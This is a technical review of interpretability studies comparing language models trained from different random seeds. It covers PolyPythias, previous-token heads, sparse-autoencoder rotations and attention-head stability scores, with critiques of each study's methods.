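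The figures for the two smallest sizes have a flaw that was discovered later. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* model card, the model at that address until 27 February 2026 had been trained on the deduplicated Pile by mistake. Pythia Paths, an anonymous web page, traced the archived test results for seed 0 at 14M and 31M to deduplicated models, and EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection still lists those models beside the new seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues compared every instance with seed 0, so at these sizes they were always comparing models that differed in training data as well as seed, which may have lowered the agreement. The three larger sizes don't have this problem.

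### Linguistic information inside the models

Besides testing the models' answers, van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a word or text from a model's internal vectors. The probes covered seven properties, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, names, sentiment and topic. A probe can learn the right labels even from random vectors, so they penalised complicated probes. This meant a probe could score well only if the information was easy to extract.

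At every size, the probes began to improve around step 1,000 and had nearly reached their final accuracy by step 10,000, with little difference between seeds. The angle between the directions that the probes used at successive checkpoints was largest between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then fell to about 20 degrees by the end.

The curves for different sizes were nearly parallel, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. PolyPythias concludes that small models are a good guide to larger ones in this respect. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, though, because any two curves that rise steeply and level off at about the same time will correlate highly. Probes also can't show which heads or MLPs supplied the information, so two seeds with equally good probes could still have different circuits.

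### Two runs that went wrong

Only two of the fifty runs had final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410M models (seeds 3 and 4), and they were the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error. If two failures occurred at random among the fifty runs, both would be in models of the same size 18% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that larger models fail more often.

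Van der Wal and colleagues also described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and how much they varied. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers left this sequence long before their test scores dropped. They reached the third state too early, skipped the fourth and later fell back to an earlier one.

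The method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final score reliably, so it gives little early warning of a failed run. It also seems to detect failures rather than small differences in quality. At 410M, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final scores, but most of that variation came from the two outliers. At 160M, where no run failed, it explained 3%. Researchers who use all ten 410M instances should at least check whether their results change without seeds 3 and 4.

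### Convergence and divergence of predictions

Kappa registers only which answer a model chooses. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that instances assign to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two instances give to token s, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Identical predictions give zero. If one instance gives "tea" 80% and "coffee" 20%, and the other gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.28 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of instances and over contexts, and put a minus sign in front so that higher values mean greater similarity.

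They preferred this measure to correlation because correlation can be misleading. For example, two untrained models give every token nearly the same probability, so their predictions are almost identical. But the correlation between them is close to zero because the tiny deviations are random.

The similarity between seeds went through four phases:

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | Predictions |
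|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | steady | nearly uniform |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | close to word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | begin to depend on context |
| 2,000 to the end | rises slowly in larger models | make more use of earlier text |

The models' error fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the instances all got better at predicting text while becoming less like each other.

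Model size mattered most in the last phase. The larger models became similar again faster, while the smallest hardly did and ended about as far apart as they were before training. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. They used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so their five 410M instances included an outlier, which appears in four of the ten possible pairs. Their 410M result therefore probably understates how similar successful runs become.

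The average also combines very different results for different words. Instances converged on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives). On rare tokens, finished models differed from one another more than untrained ones did. Answers to science questions depend mostly on content words, which may be why κ stayed at 0.5 while the larger models' predictions were slowly converging.

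The last phase begins at about the time induction heads form, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help stabilise training. The timing is weak evidence for this. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, also peaks around step 2,000 and then declines. Smaller steps could slow the changes in a model even if induction heads had no effect. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the learning-rate schedule may have affected their results, and that they tested only 4,662 tokens of English text.

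### Other suites with several seeds

Two suites from 2025 offer repeated runs that vary something besides the seed.

| Suite | Sizes | Fully trained instances | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias, with the originals | 14M to 410M | 10 per size | 300 billion |
| DataDecide | 4M to 1B | 3 per dataset at 1B, 1 at other sizes | 100 per parameter |
| Parc | 130M to 169M | 6 per design | 2.1 billion |

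DataDecide, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets and 14 sizes with three seeds for each combination. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small experiments can predict which dataset will produce the best large model. Ranking the datasets by results at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, picked the better of two datasets about 80% of the time. To save computation, they stopped the second and third seeds a quarter of the way through training, except at 1B. The 75 complete 1B runs together still needed about twice as much computation as Pythia's 12B model.

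For some datasets, accuracy at 1B had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points between seeds. A small difference between single models trained on two datasets may therefore come from the seed. Interpretability researchers could use the same 75 models to test whether a circuit varies more between datasets or between seeds. They can't do this with the PolyPythias, which share one dataset. Three models per dataset would give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds, but there would be 25 such estimates, one for each dataset.

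The Parc models vary the architecture instead. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained six instances each of a Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using ordinary attention heads. For a given seed, all three architectures trained on the same text at the same steps, and each run has 73 checkpoints.

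From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of these models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the models had different designs. Michaelov and colleagues also studied the Pythia and Stanford models. Three simple properties explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close it is in meaning to its context. Since networks with and without ordinary attention heads make such similar predictions, similar predictions are poor evidence that two networks have the same circuits.

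The Parc runs also end after only 2.1 billion tokens, the same number a Pythia model has been trained on by step 1,000, when agreement between Pythia seeds is near its peak. Longer runs might have diverged more.

Researchers can also train an extra instance if the released checkpoints are too far apart. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a period early in training when Pythia-160M does worse than chance at indirect object identification. The public checkpoints from that period are 1,000 steps apart, too far to locate the lowest point. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* repeats the first 10,000 steps on the deduplicated Pile, with a checkpoint every 50 steps through that period. Its performance on the task is lowest at step 2,850. At the speed of EleutherAI's original run, those 10,000 steps would take about 72 A100-hours.

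Repeated runs of larger models are much harder to obtain. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 project that trained ten instances of Llama-2-7B on 210 billion tokens each. By the usual formula, the ten runs together took about four times the computation of Pythia's 12B run. Their checkpoints were not public when the PolyPythias came out.

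## Previous-token heads and what it means for two models to share a mechanism

The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers can't use a head's number to find its counterpart in another instance. To test whether a circuit recurs, they first have to decide what would count as the same circuit.

### Five kinds of correspondence

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models can correspond. He borrows his approach from neurophysiology, where researchers group cells from different animals by gene expression, function, timing and connections.

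| Correspondence | What the models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | what a component does | both have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Developmental | when it forms | the heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | where it is | the heads are in layer 3, or halfway through the network |
| Relational | how it works with other components | induction heads use what previous-token heads write |
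| Configurational | the geometry of weights or activations | the heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

A head's position can be given as a layer number or as a fraction of the network's depth. The same fraction corresponds to different layer numbers in models of different depths. For example, halfway through the network is layer 3 in a six-layer model and layer 12 in a 24-layer model.

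A finding may carry over in some of these ways but not others. Induction heads carry over well in four of the five, all except the configurational. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times, sit at similar relative depths and work together with previous-token heads. The last similarity is weaker evidence because, as Trott notes, working with previous-token heads is part of the definition of an induction head. He suggests that induction heads generalise well because their task concerns tokens, which the model actually operates on, rather than a category that people imposed on it. The task also directly helps with predicting the next token.

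### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott chose previous-token heads for his experiment for the same reasons. He calls them 1-back heads. He examined nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M) and gave every head a score,

R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i,j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token j when it is working at token i. The first token has nothing before it, so the sum starts at the second.

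In "Anna put the kettle on", with one token per word, a head might give 0.9 of its attention to "Anna" when processing "put", then 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 to the preceding word at the next three positions. Its R would be 3.2 / 4, or 0.8. A head that divided its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones would score 0.32 on this sentence and 0.14 on a sentence of 20 tokens. The shorter sentence gives a higher score because early tokens have few others to attend to. An R well above what even attention would give on the same sentence indicates a preference for the previous token.

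The sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. Trott ran the whole analysis on a laptop. He averaged each head's scores over the sentences and recorded the highest-scoring head in each model at 16 checkpoints. Twelve checkpoints run from the start of training to step 1,000, and three are at steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. The sixteenth is unclear because his list gives step 1,000 twice, apparently by mistake.

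In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Trott fitted one smooth curve to the highest scores of all 36 models, with the training step as its only input. The curve accounted for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95). Over training, scores correlated at 0.99 on average between two seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. The larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores.

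This is good evidence that the timing is regular within the Pythia suite, but the timing is known only roughly. Trott had at most one checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 50,000, so two seeds whose heads finished forming thousands of steps apart could look much the same. The learning-rate schedule, which all the models shared, may also have set the timing. The larger models may score higher because they have more heads. The 410M model has 384 and the 14M model has 24, and the best of 384 will tend to beat the best of 24 even if the typical head is no different.

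The heads' position was less consistent. At 14M, the strongest previous-token heads tended to be in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, counting from one. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and attention to the previous token was lower on average in later layers. When Trott instead scored heads by dividing attention to the previous token by each token's attention to itself, the results about timing held, but those about position changed.

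Trott measured where heads attend but, as he acknowledges, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. A head may consistently attend to the previous token and copy nothing that later layers use. The experiment therefore establishes functional correspondence only in a weak sense, and it does not show whether these heads supply information to induction heads in all 36 models.

### Telling one kind of lamb from another

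In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied word meanings using pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They measured the distance between each model's vectors for "lamb" in the two sentences and compared the distances with people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings in the original Pythia-14M and 52% in the 410M model.

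They then looked for heads that attend from the noun to the adjective, and two heads in layer 3 of the 14M model stood out. One gave the adjective 76% of its attention on average. When the researchers changed the phrase to something like "friendly sort of lamb", that head attended mostly to "of", while the other still attended to the adjective. The first head seems to be largely a previous-token head that was useful in the original phrases because the adjective came right before the noun.

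To test whether the heads mattered, Rivière and Trott set the weights that direct the heads' attention to zero, and did the same to two other heads in the layer for comparison. Averaged over training, the model lost 21 percentage points more of its original performance with the chosen heads disabled than with the comparison heads disabled. In the 410M model, disabling six chosen heads had a tiny effect, perhaps because other heads served the same function.

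They repeated the search for heads, but not the knockouts, in nine other seeds of the 14M model at all 154 checkpoints. In every seed, attention to the adjective changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. The adjective always came right before the noun, so many of these may be the same heads that Trott found. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence about position.

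Training evidently tends to put the key head in the middle of this network, but not always in the same layer. A researcher who looked only in layer 3 would miss it about half the time. Still, the seeds agree far more than they would by chance. If the head's layer were picked at random from the six for each seed, the chance of all nine heads falling in the same two neighbouring layers would be about 1 in 4,000.

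The causal evidence therefore comes from one 14M instance. That instance was probably the one EleutherAI trained on deduplicated text by mistake, so its training data would also differ from that of the nine seeds. A next step could be to knock out the corresponding head in each of the nine, which would take little compute.

### Do features match after a rotation?

Attention scores relate tokens to tokens, so researchers can compare them directly between instances, and *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* uses them to match heads for this reason. The numbers in the residual stream can't be compared directly, because two models can represent the same information with different numbers. Suppose a model with a residual stream of only two numbers represents French text as (3, 0), and a later component detects it by reading the first number. Another model could represent French text as (0,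 3) and read the second number. Both would work equally well, but the first model's detector would read 0 in the second model's stream and miss the French text.

Applying any rotation to everything that writes to the residual stream also leaves the model's output unchanged, provided everything that reads from the stream is adjusted to match. *ARO* (2026) describes this symmetry for transformers with RMSNorm, a normalisation step that, in its basic form, rescales a vector without changing its direction. The task itself therefore doesn't favour one set of directions over another.

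McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that independently trained transformers do differ in this way, by what amounts to a random rotation, and that their features match once a researcher undoes it. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed of Pythia-70M and applied it to eight others. He measured its success by the explained variance,

EV = 1 − (squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

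which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. On the other seeds, EV ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative in the later layers, so guessing the average would have been better. McCann then ran the same text through two models and calculated the rotation that brought the second model's activations closest to the first's. When he applied the autoencoder to the rotated activations, EV rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

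The rotations were also very large. By the usual measure, their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with an expected 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. A more detailed statistical test also found no detectable difference between them and random rotations.

One of McCann's own controls makes the jump in EV weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a much smaller model that he had trained to track nested brackets, the autoencoder reached an EV of 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations. Noise contains no features, so a high EV may only mean that the rotated vectors have roughly the right average and covariance. The rotations' apparent randomness isn't evidence of shared features either. The fitting procedure returns the best available rotation for any two networks, and that rotation would presumably look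 random even if the networks had nothing in common.

A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. McCann reports average correlations of 0.01 to 0.07 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore recovers some real correspondence between the models. But even at a correlation of 0.44, a feature's activity in one model accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the remaining difference as small.

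One of McCann's results seems to conflict with the hypothesis. He also trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared their feature directions without rotating them. In the middle layers, at least 99% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. If the seeds differed by a random rotation, the best match among the roughly 4,000 directions in each dictionary should be only about 0.16. McCann takes the high similarity to mean that this common measure of universality is misleading, but he doesn't explain how the directions can line up so well if the spaces they come from do not.

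The figure is also surprisingly high compared with results from within a single network. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two autoencoders that differed only in their seed, and just 42% of their features matched under a stricter rule. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matching features fell from 92% to 55% as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,768 features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia-70M model and found an average similarity of 0.376, on a scale where identical ones score 1. The measures differ, but one would not expect autoencoders trained on two different networks to agree more than autoencoders trained on the same network. McCann's autoencoders may have started from the same random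 directions and moved little during training. Repeating the comparison with different starting points would test this.

The rotation also may not be completely random. Some transformers have a few dimensions in the residual stream with unusually large values, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, as a suspected cause. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tests Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately, on a small matrix problem. Rotating the starting weights changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but did not affect plain gradient descent. However, random starting weights favour no direction on average, so large rotations between seeds are still possible.

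A rotation can't make the components of two models match, either. In the bracket models, McCann aligned the seeds as well as he could and used the effect of removing each component from one model to predict the effect in another. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, even though these models shared their input and output weights. He also recommends rotating a steering vector (a direction added to the activations to change a model's behaviour) before using it in another instance. He showed that unrotated vectors don't work properly in Pythia-70M, but he didn't show that rotated ones do.

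So researchers should align two residual streams before they conclude that a feature is missing from one of them. It is still unclear whether the features would then match, and McCann's single-author preprint needs independent replication.

### Describing one model or generalising

All this matters less if the purpose of interpretability is to describe individual models. Trott grants that generality would then be no concern, but replies that researchers have mostly wanted to find universal circuits, partly because these would make their work much easier. That describes the research fairly, but someone who has to vouch for one deployed model can still use results from other instances only as suggestions about where to look.

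Even if a program could find the circuits in each new model, Trott thinks researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike and a vocabulary for describing the differences among thousands of circuits. A more immediate problem is that an automated search can return different circuits for the same network when it starts from a different random point, as Drori's experiments on sparse models showed. Without a definition of when two mechanisms are the same, nobody could tell whether two results reflected two mechanisms or one. Automation would, however, make it far easier to test a claim on many instances.

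Trott also concedes that previous-token heads are simple and that models of one design trained from different random seeds are a narrow group. He chose an easy case, reasoning that if findings don't generalise here, they are unlikely to generalise elsewhere.

The hardest objection is that two circuits need only perform the same function to count as the same. Trott partly agrees. He thinks function is probably the only strictly necessary kind of correspondence, and treats the other four as ways to organise differences and gain confidence in a match. Whether two circuits match then depends largely on how finely one describes their function. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split four tasks, including indirect object identification, into 32 variants. In fewer than half of the pairs of variants tested, a circuit found on one also explained the model's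 behaviour on the other. Two models could therefore share a function under a broad description but not under a narrow one.

The number of components can differ as well. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their seed. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate at indirect object identification. The researchers used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of heads that could switch the answer often enough. This set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. With a stricter threshold of 95%, it had either two or three heads in the five models, depending on the seed.

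That doesn't necessarily mean they use different algorithms. A pair of heads fails the test at 94.9% success and passes at 95.1%, so a tiny difference can change the count. In one model, the count at this threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. Counting heads is therefore a poor way to define a mechanism.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a test that doesn't depend on how heads are numbered or how many there are. They alter parts of a model that play no role in the task, so the resulting variant should still solve it the same way. They then check whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its variant or to those of a second model. If each is closer about half the time, the score is near 1 and the two models count as sharing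 an interpretation. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

They first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks from each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so comparing only their outputs would put them in one group. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test can therefore separate algorithms that give the same answers, and its scores also reflect that some are more alike than others.

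On indirect object identification, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models gave an average score of 0.13, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to understand how the 2.8B model does this task. This fits earlier studies that found one circuit throughout the Pythia sizes and another in GPT-2. But models in a family also share their training text and most of their design, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differed. DataDecide's models, which share one design but were trained on 25 different datasets, could help separate these explanations.

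## Attention heads in GPT-style models trained up to fifty times

Trott followed one kind of attention head across training runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, published in February 2026, Karan Bali and three colleagues in Montreal compared every head in a model with the heads in up to 49 other instances of the same model, without first deciding what any head was for. They concluded that heads in the middle layers differ most between runs, and that a common training setting makes heads more consistent. Both conclusions depend on how they scored similarity.

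### 1,210 models

Bali and colleagues trained 26 configurations of a GPT-style decoder. Twenty-four cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. They trained each of these 24 with 50 seeds. The other two are GPT-2 small with each optimiser, which they trained with only five seeds each.

The smaller models were trained on 2 billion tokens from C4, a public collection of web text, and the GPT-2 small models on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Both groups are lightly trained compared with Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The code and the weights of all the instances are public. No other suite discussed so far has as many instances of one design.

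### How the stability score works

For a given prompt, a head's attention matrix has one row per token. The row shows how the head divides its attention between that token and the earlier ones, so it adds up to 1. The score for a head h takes four steps:

1. Run one prompt through two instances. Write out the attention matrix of h, and that of a head k in the other instance, as two long lists of numbers a and b. Calculate their cosine similarity, Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²). Attention is never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1.
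2. Average this over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in the same layer of the other instance, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with each of the other instances, and average the results.

With N instances, the stability of h is therefore

S(h) = [best match in instance 2 + … + best match in instance N] / (N − 1)

Suppose each layer has only two heads and the only prompt is "Anna drank tea". Head h belongs to the first instance and attends to the previous token. The second instance has heads k₁ and k₂.

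| Row | h | k₁ | k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| "drank" | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| "tea" | 0, 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The similarity between h and k₁ is 2.6 / √(3 × 2.36), or 0.98. The similarity between h and k₂ is 2 / √(3 × 3), or 0.67. The best match is k₁, so the second instance contributes 0.98. If the best match in a third instance had a similarity of 0.90, the stability of h would be 0.94.

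### The dip in the middle layers

In the 8-layer model with MLPs and eight heads per layer, trained with Adam, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the end. The other deep models had a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

A head might score badly only because its counterpart is one layer up or down, as sometimes happened with the noun-to-adjective heads in Rivière and Trott's study. Bali and colleagues checked this by letting each head match heads in any layer. Scores rose slightly but the dip remained, so displaced heads can't be the main cause. Most best matches still came from the same layer, although in the middle of the network more came from neighbouring layers.

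The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, but some of that growth would occur even if stability varied at random. In that case, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of eight layers would be about two and a half times the gap between two layers. The least stable layer was repeatedly near the middle, which random variation would not produce, so there is probably a real pattern, but its growth with depth is hard to measure from this gap. Comparing 8-layer models with the 12-layer GPT-2 small is also a poor test of depth, because GPT-2 small is wider and was trained on more text from a different source.

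Stability also fell sharply as prompts got longer, especially in the middle layers. The researchers tested this by cutting the same 20 texts to lengths between 5 and 50 words. They suggest that longer prompts give the tokens more ways to interact, so two instances can differ more.

### What would unrelated heads score?

In the example above, k₂ always attends to the first token, a different function from h's, yet the two heads have a similarity of 0.67. A score of 0.70 therefore means little without a baseline for unrelated heads, which Bali and colleagues don't report.

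The baseline depends on prompt length. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is the same in every head, and in the next few rows there are only a few tokens to attend to. If two heads each attended to one randomly chosen token per row, their expected similarity would be 0.46 on a five-token prompt and 0.09 on a 50-token prompt. This must explain some of the fall in stability as prompts get longer, but the reported scores don't show how much.

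Heads can also score as similar because many of them attend mainly to the first token. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that 43% to 78% of heads do so in models with around a billion parameters. Suppose two heads each give 60% of their attention to the first token and 40% to one other token, which is never the same for both heads. On a long prompt their similarity is about 0.69, almost exactly the fifth layer's score. The published results therefore don't rule out that the fifth layer is at chance level, though this example doesn't show that it is, because smaller models may have fewer such heads.

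Keeping only the best match raises the scores further, as it did when Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that when layers are compared, this inflation grows with the number of comparisons. If unrelated heads had an average similarity of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of eight would score about 0.74 and the best of 16 about 0.78. Averaging over 49 instances doesn't remove this inflation, because every score in the average is already a maximum. Bali and colleagues cite the effect to explain why scores rose when they searched across layers. It may also be why the gap between layers was somewhat smaller in their 16-head models than in their 8-head models.

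Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations no longer belong to the same texts as the other model's, and then recalculate the maximum. Repeating this many times shows how high the maximum gets by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also uses this method, with the same shuffle for all layers. The method would need changing for attention heads, because a previous-token head has much the same attention matrix on every prompt of a given length. Shuffling the prompts would barely lower its score, so a perfectly reproducible head would look like a product of chance. Random mixtures of heads, similar to the mixtures of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues used, might make a better baseline.

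Bali and colleagues did make one measurement close to a baseline, calculating how similar the heads in a layer are to each other within a single model. Heads were most alike in the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle, so similarity follows the same shape as the stability curve. If all the heads in a layer are alike, each will almost perfectly match any head it is paired with in another instance.

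This could even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the average similarity between heads is 0.95 in the first layer and 0.40 in the fifth. The best match would then beat a random choice by 0.05 in the first layer and 0.30 in the fifth, so middle-layer heads would have the clearest one-to-one counterparts. The researchers treat the distinctness of middle-layer heads as a separate finding and don't correct the stability scores for it.

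The matching also isn't one-to-one, so if the first instance has two induction heads and the second has only one, both heads can match the same head and get high scores. The four two-layer models in *Embryology of a Language Model* differed in this way, and a stability score could miss the difference.

### The effect of weight decay

Bali and colleagues looked for layer properties associated with low stability and found that unstable layers tend to have larger query weights, which help determine what a head attends to. They calculated the correlation between stability and query weight size across the layers of each configuration. The eight 2-layer configurations are uninformative because a correlation calculated from two data points is always 1 or −1. In the other 18, the correlation was always negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. Both quantities change with depth, so the correlation doesn't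 show that one causes the other.

The comparison of optimisers is a more direct test. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new weight = old weight − ηu − ηλ × old weight

Here u is Adam's usual update, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Without the last term, AdamW is the same as Adam. For the models with up to eight layers, λ was 0.1 for AdamW and both versions had a learning rate of 0.0001, so the experiment isolates weight decay well in these models.

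AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models. In the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs, heads were only slightly more stable. Perplexity on a separate set of Wikipedia text was nearly unchanged, so the extra stability seems to come with little or no loss in performance. Head outputs were also smaller with AdamW, which fits the researchers' idea that heads become unstable when weights grow unchecked.

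Weight decay may work partly by removing the influence of the initial weights. With these settings, each step shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000. At five sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, a run takes about 390,000 steps, enough to reduce a weight that received no other updates to 2% of its initial value. Since a seed acts partly through the initial weights, a network that retains less of them should depend less on the seed. One could test this by training models that share their initial weights but not their data order, with and without decay.

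Another, less welcome explanation is that smaller query weights make attention more even, and even patterns resemble each other whichever tokens the heads favour. Suppose two heads can each attend to ten tokens and favour different ones, with a score 4 points above the rest. After the softmax, which converts scores into shares of attention, each head gives its favoured token 86%, and the similarity of the two rows is 0.04. If the scores are half as large, that share falls to 45% and the similarity rises to 0.36, although the heads still favour different tokens. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that AdamW raises the similarity of matched heads more than that of unmatched ones.

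The GPT-2 small versions also differed in learning rate, which the published training settings list as 0.00005 for Adam and 0.0001 for AdamW. Either the weight decay or the doubled learning rate could have caused the improvement, so the 8-layer models are the better evidence.

### Is the residual stream more stable?

Bali and colleagues suggest that the instances make similar predictions, despite their different heads, because the residual stream is more consistent than the heads. They measured its consistency with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two models' tables of similarities. A value of 1 means that the tables agree perfectly. Rotating a model's activations doesn't affect the result, so CKA avoids the problem of different directions that McCann described. In all the configurations,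 the CKA of the residual stream was higher than the stability of the heads.

But the two numbers are on different scales. CKA can also be very high by chance when the activations have more dimensions than there are inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the most common version of CKA. For two sets of N random vectors with P numbers each, it simplifies to

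chance level ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

Bali and colleagues used 100 prompts but don't specify whether they compared one vector per prompt or one per token, which affects the score expected by chance. With one vector per prompt, unrelated random vectors would score about 0.84 for the small models, whose residual stream is 512 numbers wide, and 0.88 at GPT-2 small's width of 768. With one vector per token, there might be 4,000 inputs, and the chance level would be only 0.11. These figures are only a rough guide because the researchers used a different kernel (the rule for calculating similarity between inputs) from the one assumed here.

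A debiased version of CKA largely solves the problem. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled one of the two datasets, the debiased version fell to zero, while the ordinary version stayed high. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the activations even raised ordinary CKA. The stability paper doesn't mention debiasing.

Even a debiased CKA of 0.9 would not be comparable with a cosine similarity of 0.7 between attention matrices. A fair test would apply the same index to the heads' outputs and the residual stream, with a shuffled control for each. The residual stream also has an advantage because it carries information about which token is at each position, which is the same in every instance. The researchers' conclusion is plausible, since the instances predict text about equally well, but their comparison doesn't establish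 it.

### Do the unstable heads matter?

The instability of some heads matters little unless those heads are useful. Bali and colleagues removed each head of one instance in turn, measured how much the perplexity rose, and correlated the increase with the head's stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative in later layers, so less stable heads were relatively more important there.

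With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to reach the usual threshold for significance, so most of these individual results are weak evidence. Removing one head at a time can also understate its importance if other heads take over its function, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. The abstract of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* states without qualification that unstable heads in deeper layers become more important than their neighbours. The lay summary on the website of ICML, the conference that accepted the paper, limits this to "some deeper layers", which fits the evidence better.

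### One anchor and five instances

The main results compare the heads of one instance, the anchor, with those of the other 49. An unusual anchor would lower the scores in all 49 comparisons, so having 50 instances gives less protection against an unrepresentative result than it appears to. The weights are public, so anyone could repeat the calculation with each instance as the anchor and see how much the dip varies.

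At 12 layers there are only four comparisons per anchor. That is probably enough to confirm that the large dip seen in the 8-layer models also occurs in GPT-2 small, but not to estimate its usual depth. Three of Oskin's eight runs of a very similar model failed, and a single failure here would spoil a quarter of the comparisons, or all of them if the failed run were the anchor.

Five instances can be more informative when the measurement is causal. He et al. tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each of their five models. This let them show that the number of heads needed for the indirect object task differs between seeds, though not how often.

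### Was it the first such comparison?

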